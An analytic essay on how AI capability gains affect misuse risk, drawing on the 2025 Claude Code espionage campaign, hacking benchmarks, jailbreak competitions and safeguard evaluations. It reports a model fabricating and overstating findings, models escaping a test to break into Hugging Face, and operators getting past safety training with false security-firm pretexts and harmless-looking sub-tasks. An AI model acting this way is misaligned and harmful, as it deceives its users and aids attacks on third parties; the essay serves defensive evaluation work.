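In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

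The group still had to get past Claude's safety training. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The times below come from two examples in Anthropic's account.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
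|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Finding a way in | Mapped systems, found a weakness and wrote the code to use it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tested what they opened | Authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
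| Keeping records | Wrote them all | None reported |

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The group's operators therefore had to check every result, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Trying a false password shows that it is wrong, though the failed login may leave a trace. An overstated discovery is harder to catch because the person checking it has to know what the target has already published.

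The approval points also kept errors from accumulating. At 90% reliability per step, five steps in a row succeed 59% of the time. If a person checks the work after every five steps, a failure means redoing five steps instead of 20. A more reliable model needs fewer checks, so the same number of operators could attack more targets. For a skilled group like this one, fewer mistakes would mainly increase the scale of its operations, since it had already broken into some targets with a model whose output included fabrications.

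Anthropic doesn't report how many of Claude's findings were false or how long the operators spent checking them, so readers can't tell how much the errors slowed the campaign. The account also comes from a single company, which could observe what the group did with Claude but not what it did elsewhere.

### Hacking ability since then

OpenAI measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November.

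The rise is steep, but these scores are a poor guide to reliability. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on a later model, OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and uses a measure that gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solved a challenge on one attempt in ten would get credit for it about 72% of the time. That measure is relevant for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it greatly overstates the chances of one who can try only once.

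In January 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in a simulation of the Equifax breach, one of the costliest in history. Sonnet 4.5 used only standard hacking tools, whereas earlier models had needed custom ones to attack similar networks. It succeeded in two of five trials, according to a passage from Anthropic's post about the test that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's article. Schneier wrote in the article, *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), that models were improving faster than he had expected.

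Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, was a much larger advance. Its main strength was writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with the earlier Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

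Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders can't check what went into the training, but the explanation fits the way errors compound over long tasks. An exploit often requires a series of steps that all have to work, so a model that makes fewer errors at each step can go from almost never succeeding to succeeding regularly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

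Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They were still software engineers, so their experience is weak evidence about people who can't program.

### When software can check the answer

Invented findings are a smaller obstacle when a program can test them. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's experiments caused memory errors, which standard tools detect automatically. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 supplied for Mozilla were real, although the model could hardly write an exploit. The automatic check had already removed the false ones. In terms of the 20-step calculation, the check gave an error-prone model a way to recover.

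Checking whether a flaw matters takes more judgment, but Mythos Preview was good at that too. Security contractors reviewed 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws, because companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In the heavily audited curl library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concludes that the model generally raised fewer false alarms than earlier ones, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. With fewer false alarms, people spend less time checking, the work that had slowed the espionage group.

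Models remained much less reliable at completing whole operations. On CyScenarioBench, a model gets credit only if it finishes an entire simulated operation in one attempt. Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 36.7%. A model with 95% reliability per step would have roughly the same success rate as Mythos 5 over 20 steps.

Such limits have not lasted long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at first found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial network, though its performance was still rising when it reached the test's compute limit. Epoch AI reports that the version released to Anthropic's partners later completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

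### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates for software tasks as about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling every four months. It also reports that an update in November 2026, which added much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) also reports that these abilities are getting harder to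 measure.

A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of its 12-hour tasks. If it fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/H),

where H is the time horizon. The model would then complete tasks of about 3.9 hours with 80% reliability, but could manage 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. An attacker who can afford many failures gets the benefit of the long horizon, while one who has to succeed the first time is limited to something nearer the short one.

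Real tasks don't follow the formula closely. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

The horizons are also imprecise. Cotra points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

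A bigger problem with applying these figures to misuse is that they may not hold for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from another index, so the comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But it is good evidence that success on tidy tasks overstates how long a model can work dependably on messy ones.

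Models have improved less at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Much of hacking is closer to tasks with clear-cut results, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Deciding which stolen documents matter depends more on judgment, and it was one of the things Claude got wrong in 2025.

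### Novices in biology

Wrong answers that might hold back a novice in a laboratory are harder to detect than a software crash. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two controlled studies of whether models help untrained people with biology.

In one study of planning, non-experts tried to write a workable laboratory protocol for a task involving a virus, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The Wikipedia experiments lacked this kind of comparison. The people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet.

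The effect is large, but odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the corresponding figure for the AI group would be 34%. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, it would be 82%.

In the other study, a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

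The two results are compatible. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of passing each of five stages, one of which is planning. The novice passes all five about 3% of the time. Multiplying the odds of passing the planning stage by 4.7 raises the chance of passing it to 82%, but raises the chance of passing all five only to about 5%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss a difference that small.

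The trial could also have missed a larger effect. Assuming two equal groups and a 10% completion rate without AI, the completion rate with AI would have had to be about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

The studies also do not establish that wrong answers were the barrier. A participant can fail because the model's advice was wrong, because they asked the wrong question, or because they lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. A more accurate model will help a novice very little if manual skill is the main obstacle, but the models of late 2026 could produce a different result if bad advice is. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving another group instructions that experts had checked. If that group also failed, better answers from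 a model would be unlikely to help.

A model's errors matter less to users with more expertise. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of roughly 5%. A laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates can use a model that is usually wrong, but someone who can test only a few and can't interpret the results depends much more on the model being right.

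### Knowing more and guessing more

A model can become more capable without becoming more honest about the limits of its knowledge. One way to measure that honesty is to take the factual questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it is not the share of its answers that are wrong. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

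| | Correct | Wrong guesses | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, guesses often (60% rate) | 70 | 18 | 12 | 20% |
| Knows less, rarely guesses (4% rate) | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |

A misuser who can check the answers would do better with the more knowledgeable model, because wrong guesses only waste some time. One who can't check them might do better with the less knowledgeable model, since its answers are usually right and it indicates when to look elsewhere. A state-sponsored hacking group is more like the first case, and a novice in a laboratory is more like the second.

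Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it more reliable, and can also help people misuse it. If Claude had told the espionage group in 2025 that it had found no working passwords, the group would have had less to check. But a patient asking about a drug interaction needs the same honesty, and making models bluff to frustrate criminals would harm far more people than it protected.

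### What defenders gain

Developers can switch off a sandbox's network connection and keep most of the benefit of running code, but they have no similar way to make a model less accurate only for attackers. The main argument for releasing more capable models anyway is that defenders use the same skills.

There is plenty of evidence that they do. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before any wider release. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. After OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more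 than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had worried they would, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run too, though they warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

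The short term could be difficult because finding flaws is faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Even after a fix is written, every user has to install it, and Mythos Preview could also turn known flaws into exploits before people had updated their software. Equifax was breached through a known flaw that it hadn't patched. A large bank can speed up its updates, but a small hospital with old equipment may not be able to. So even if defenders gain on average, some organisations could end up worse off.

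### One model with two levels of access

Developers can also offer a model's full abilities to some users and a restricted version to everyone else. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a similar scheme for people working on cyber defence.

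This arrangement keeps the general gain in reliability for everyone. An accountant and a security researcher get equally careful work, but only the researcher gets help writing an exploit. The check on users is also stronger. The operators in the 2025 campaign only had to tell Claude they worked for a security firm, whereas an applicant for Mythos must pass a verification programme. A state could still get access by setting up a plausible company or stealing an approved customer's account.

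Fable's safeguards also have to resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would cost $14,000 or more. That would deter most casual misusers, but a government could easily pay several times as much.

The restrictions also affect honest users. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. A toxicology student outside an approved organisation therefore gets less help than the model could give.

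The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies set capability thresholds to decide when safeguards like these are necessary, but each company controls access only to its own models. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Writing exploits for those flaws is harder, and Anthropic had a clear lead there. Epoch AI estimates that a typical leading model would have caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months after its release, around November 2026.

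## How often do upgrades create offsetting risks?

A list of seven upgrades that opened misuse pathways can't show how common such upgrades are, because it leaves out the upgrades that opened none. No one seems to have published a count of how many upgrades in a defined set created offsetting risks. The partial evidence suggests that more capable models are not reliably easier or harder to misuse, and that the effort developers put into safeguards matters more than capability.

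### What a count would need

For each upgrade, a researcher would have to find out whether it opened a new pathway, whether anyone used that pathway to cause harm, and whether the harm outweighed the benefit. EchoLeak was a new pathway, but it has no known victims. The 2025 espionage group used Claude Code to break into a handful of organisations, but nobody has compared that damage with the value of a more capable coding agent to everyone else.

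Incident databases can't show how often upgrades create offsetting risks, because they have no entries for upgrades that caused no trouble. The OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* is a typical entry. It records a new pathway for misuse, which its AI-generated text classes as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. Suppose the database listed 20 harmful upgrades from one year. The rate would be 50% if developers had released 40 upgrades that year and 1% if they had released 2,000, but the database wouldn't show which was true.

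Upgrades are also hard to count separately, since a new model may have different training, a longer context window and stronger filters all at once. To count them properly, researchers would need to list the upgrades in advance and test the same model with and without each one. Even if they tested 50 randomly chosen upgrades and found no offsetting risks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

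### Safety scores and general ability

Comparisons between models are the nearest substitute. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether models with more general ability also do better on safety tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. A standard statistical method then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separated the models. Each model's general ability was its weighted total:

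capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on it and their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | Correlation with general ability |
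|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Resisting jailbreaks computed from a model's internals (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more accurate but no better at resisting jailbreaks. The more capable models also had more knowledge that could help someone misuse them, though this is almost true by definition, because the test measures a model's knowledge and not whether it would reveal it to a user. Around half of the safety tests the researchers studied made it easy to present a gain in general ability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing."

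The jailbreak correlations are weak. With 26 models, a correlation has to be about 0.39 away from zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the TAP result passes that threshold, narrowly. Models from the same developer also tend to be similar, so these 26 models provide weaker evidence than 26 independent ones would.

### Safety tests that disagree

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 53 models and 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on ability tests than with one another.

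Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher refusal rate after an upgrade may only mean that the model has become more cautious about everything. Different refusal tests often ranked the same models in unrelated orders. Across the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring method was a better predictor of whether tests agreed than the subject was. Two researchers using different refusal tests could therefore disagree about whether the same upgrade had made a model less safe.

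*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety tests, while three explained 77%. Comparing a single "safety score" before and after an upgrade can therefore miss a loss in one of these abilities that is offset by a gain in another.

Small samples can also produce trade-offs that aren't real. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models and found that those better at recognising harmless agent behaviour were worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The retrieval experiment that linked better reading to fewer harmful answers used only five models.

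Some scores reward the wrong thing. R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. It uses the F1 score, which gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

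A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues also used AgentHarm, giving models higher safety scores the less of a harmful task they completed. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score of the 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. But in the tests of SafeKeep, the same model refused only 5% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when run without the safeguard. The set-ups differed, but the model probably scored well mostly because it failed at the tasks. An upgrade that made it more competent would lower its safety score even if its refusal rate stayed the same.

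### Attacks on stronger models

Public competitions test models against people who keep revising their attacks. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes, and participants found attacks that worked on every model. The average attack success rate was 5.7% for direct requests and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material. An agent that reads documents or web pages is exposed to this second, more successful kind of attack.

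More capable models were slightly harder to attack in this competition, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness, but it drew on the same competition, so the two results are not independent evidence.

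A later competition did provide new evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing the attack in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

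The correlation between ability and attack success was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong protective effect to a modest harmful one. Most of the models were tested with reasoning turned off, although people often use models with it on.

Differences between developers were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were harder to hijack, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Comparing models from the same company comes closer to isolating the effect of an upgrade, because their safety training probably varies less.

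A new version can also be a clear improvement. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, since people had developed some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

All these rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the organisers had repeated the competition several times by August 2026. They planned new scenarios for each round, which keeps the test current but makes trends harder to measure.

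### When the attacker is also a model

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them write jailbreaks for other models, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects.

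Attackers succeeded more often the higher they scored on the exam. Targets became harder to break as their own scores rose, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted the relation

ln(p/(1 − p)) = kδ + c,

where p is the attack success rate and δ is the attacker's ability minus the target's, with both exam scores converted to log-odds. The fitted constants k and c depend on the target. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1.5 and c is 0. An attacker as capable as its target then succeeds 50% of the time. If an upgrade raises the target's ability by one unit, the rate falls to 18%. If someone later releases an open model that is also one unit better than the old attacker, the rate returns to 50%.

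On this account, greater ability can itself make a model safer, but only until attackers get better models too. Safety training can make this protection last longer. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy safety tuning works.

Panfilov and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* as also having found that more capable models resist jailbreaks better, but by its scoring, more capable models tended to resist them slightly less. The methods may explain the difference. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues replayed ready-made jailbreaks on models from 2024 or earlier, while Panfilov and colleagues let attackers adapt to each target and included newer models. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so neither study isolates the effect of capability.

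The weak correlations in the competitions could still fit the Panfilov curve. If skilled people were better at manipulation than nearly all the models were at resisting it, differences between the models would have had little effect on the outcome.

### How long experts need to break the safeguards

The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is a more direct measure of safeguards. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this time had increased from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between an earlier system and a later one for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Testers only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system, but they had to invent a new attack for the later one.

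Other areas had weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about the same time, and probably refers to the same test.

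The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 cover different subjects, so they don't show that progress has stopped. Six hours for hacking requests may be a large improvement if such requests previously took minutes. The testers' methods have also improved. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers have better tools and still need hours, the safeguards have probably become stronger.

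Old attacks have also stopped working. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because testing ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model. Developers can train against attacks they know about, so these counts are weaker evidence of how well the models resist new ones.

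Better safeguards on one model prevent less misuse if people can switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in July 2026 tests, but breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300, and breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking requests cost $24. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

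### What made safeguards stronger

The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of newly found jailbreaks. Its example of safety training is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. This method used reasoning ability meant for harder problems as a safeguard, so o1's gain in ability created no offsetting risk on OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

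More reasoning does not always have this effect. In the 2025 competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference. Reasoning did help Kimi K2 in the later competition. Replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off, even though people had developed some of them against the reasoning version. Extra reasoning probably helps most when the model uses it to check whether it should follow an instruction.

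Finding the remaining weaknesses now takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A developer that adds the same abilities without a similar search can't assume its model will resist misuse as well.

### Weighing an upgrade's benefit against its risk

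None of these studies compares the new misuse an upgrade enables with the errors it prevents. Retrieval is a useful worked example because An and colleagues measured how much it raised the rate of unsafe replies in one model. The other figures in the example are assumptions.

| Quantity | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
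| Harmful queries | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Unsafe replies to harmful queries | 0.3% | 9.2% | Measured in Llama-3-8B |
| Errors on other queries | 10% | 5% | Assumed |

Retrieval raises the number of unsafe replies from 3 to 92, which is 89 more. It also cuts the number of ordinary errors from 99,900 to 49,950. If an unsafe reply is w times as bad as an ordinary error, the upgrade is a net loss when

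89w > 49,950, or w > about 561.

If an unsafe reply is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, the new misuse offsets about 18% of the benefit. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the offset is about 178%, so people were better off without retrieval.

More generally, let h be the share of queries that are harmful. Let e₀ and e₁ be the error rates before and after the upgrade, and u₀ and u₁ the rates of unsafe replies. The break-even value is then

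w* = ((1 − h)/h) × (e₀ − e₁)/(u₁ − u₀).

It varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even value of w |
|---|---|
| None | about 561 |
| 1 query in 100 is harmful | about 56 |
| 1 query in 10,000 is harmful | about 5,600 |
| Errors fall only from 10% to 9% | about 112 |
| Unsafe replies rise only from 0.3% to 1%, roughly as in Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 7,100 |
| The upgrade attracts 2,000 more harmful queries | about 183 |
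| Misusers could easily have found nine-tenths of the extra unsafe content elsewhere | about 5,600 |

The upgrade is a net benefit in all these versions if an unsafe reply is only 50 times as bad as an ordinary error. That may be a fair weight when the unsafe reply gives generic advice already on Wikipedia.

### Severe harms

An average weight can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose that an ordinary error wastes one dollar's worth of a user's time, so the errors that retrieval prevents are worth $49,950. Suppose also that most of the 89 extra unsafe replies do no damage, but each has a small chance of leading to one serious harm. The upgrade becomes a net loss if that chance is higher than the following:

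| Cost of the serious harm | Break-even chance per extra unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 178 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 17,800 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 1.8 million |

A test the size of An and colleagues' could not show whether one unsafe reply in 1.8 million leads to a disaster. That depends on who is asking, what else they need and whether anyone stops them. For the worst harms, deciding whether an upgrade creates an offsetting risk therefore depends far more on judgments about attackers than on the measured rise in unsafe replies from 0.3% to 9.2%.

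Ordinary errors can also be severe, which favours the upgrade. If one in 10,000 of the prevented errors would have seriously injured someone, retrieval prevents about five such injuries. More than 5.6% of the extra unsafe replies would have to cause an equally serious injury to outweigh that benefit. The upgrade could easily be a net benefit for an assistant that nurses use to check doses, but it might do net harm in one that answers anonymous questions from a private chemistry archive, even if both ran on the same model.

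## Should developers red-team every capability gain?

A developer can't weigh an upgrade's benefit against its risk without measuring how the upgrade changes the risk. A short automated comparison is quick enough to run on every upgrade. Full red-teaming, in which skilled people spend days devising new attacks, takes too much work to repeat each time and can cause harm of its own. Current laws and company policies rarely require either kind of test for a new feature on an existing model, because they focus on new models and catastrophic harms.

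### What the test would involve

The developer would send a system the same harmful requests twice, once with the upgrade off and once with it on, keeping the model, instructions, safeguards and judge the same. A search or code tool is easy to switch off. For a longer context window, the developer would cap inputs at the old length. An upgrade that comes from retraining can't be switched off, so the developer would have to compare the new model with the old one, and any other differences between them would make the upgrade's effect harder to isolate.

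Suppose the developer sends n = 1,000 requests. In b = 30 cases only the upgraded system gives an unsafe reply, and in c = 10 cases only the old one does. The change in the rate of unsafe replies is

(b − c)/n = 2.0 percentage points,

with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.63 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the upgrade has probably made the system less safe. Models often give different answers to the same request, so a careful tester would repeat each request and compare averages.

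Rerunning a stored set of jailbreaks isn't enough to test a new version. Most of the jailbreaks that An and colleagues tuned without documents failed on Llama-3-8B once it had documents, even though plain harmful questions had started to work. Human or automated attackers therefore need equal time to adapt to each version. The test should also include harmless requests, because a system that can no longer do anything would otherwise look safe. With agents, testers have to check actions as well as replies.

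Customers use features together, so the developer would repeat the comparison with the features that will ship beside the new one. These attack success rates are invented:

| | Browser off | Browser on |
|---|---|---|
| Code tool off | 1% | 3% |
| Code tool on | 2% | 20% |

Alone, the code tool adds one percentage point and the browser adds two. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 4%. The other 16 points come from the combination:

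p(both) − p(code) − p(browser) + p(neither) = 20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16.

A developer who tested each feature separately would miss most of this risk. The theft of chats from Grok depended on such a combination.

### What triggers a new evaluation now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company reports on the risks of its released models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

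Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests each new frontier model from Google DeepMind for dangerous capabilities before the model's first general release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such changes after further training, so it might not review a tool that programmers connect to a finished model. However, it tries to run the original tests with the kinds of supporting software that people are likely to add later.

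OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closest to mentioning features. For models covered by the EU AI Act, the company promises a new risk assessment if it has reason to think something has materially undermined its grounds for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training that changes a model's abilities and integrations that materially increase risk. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests in between. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may go further, since the company describes it as including practices beyond what the law requires.

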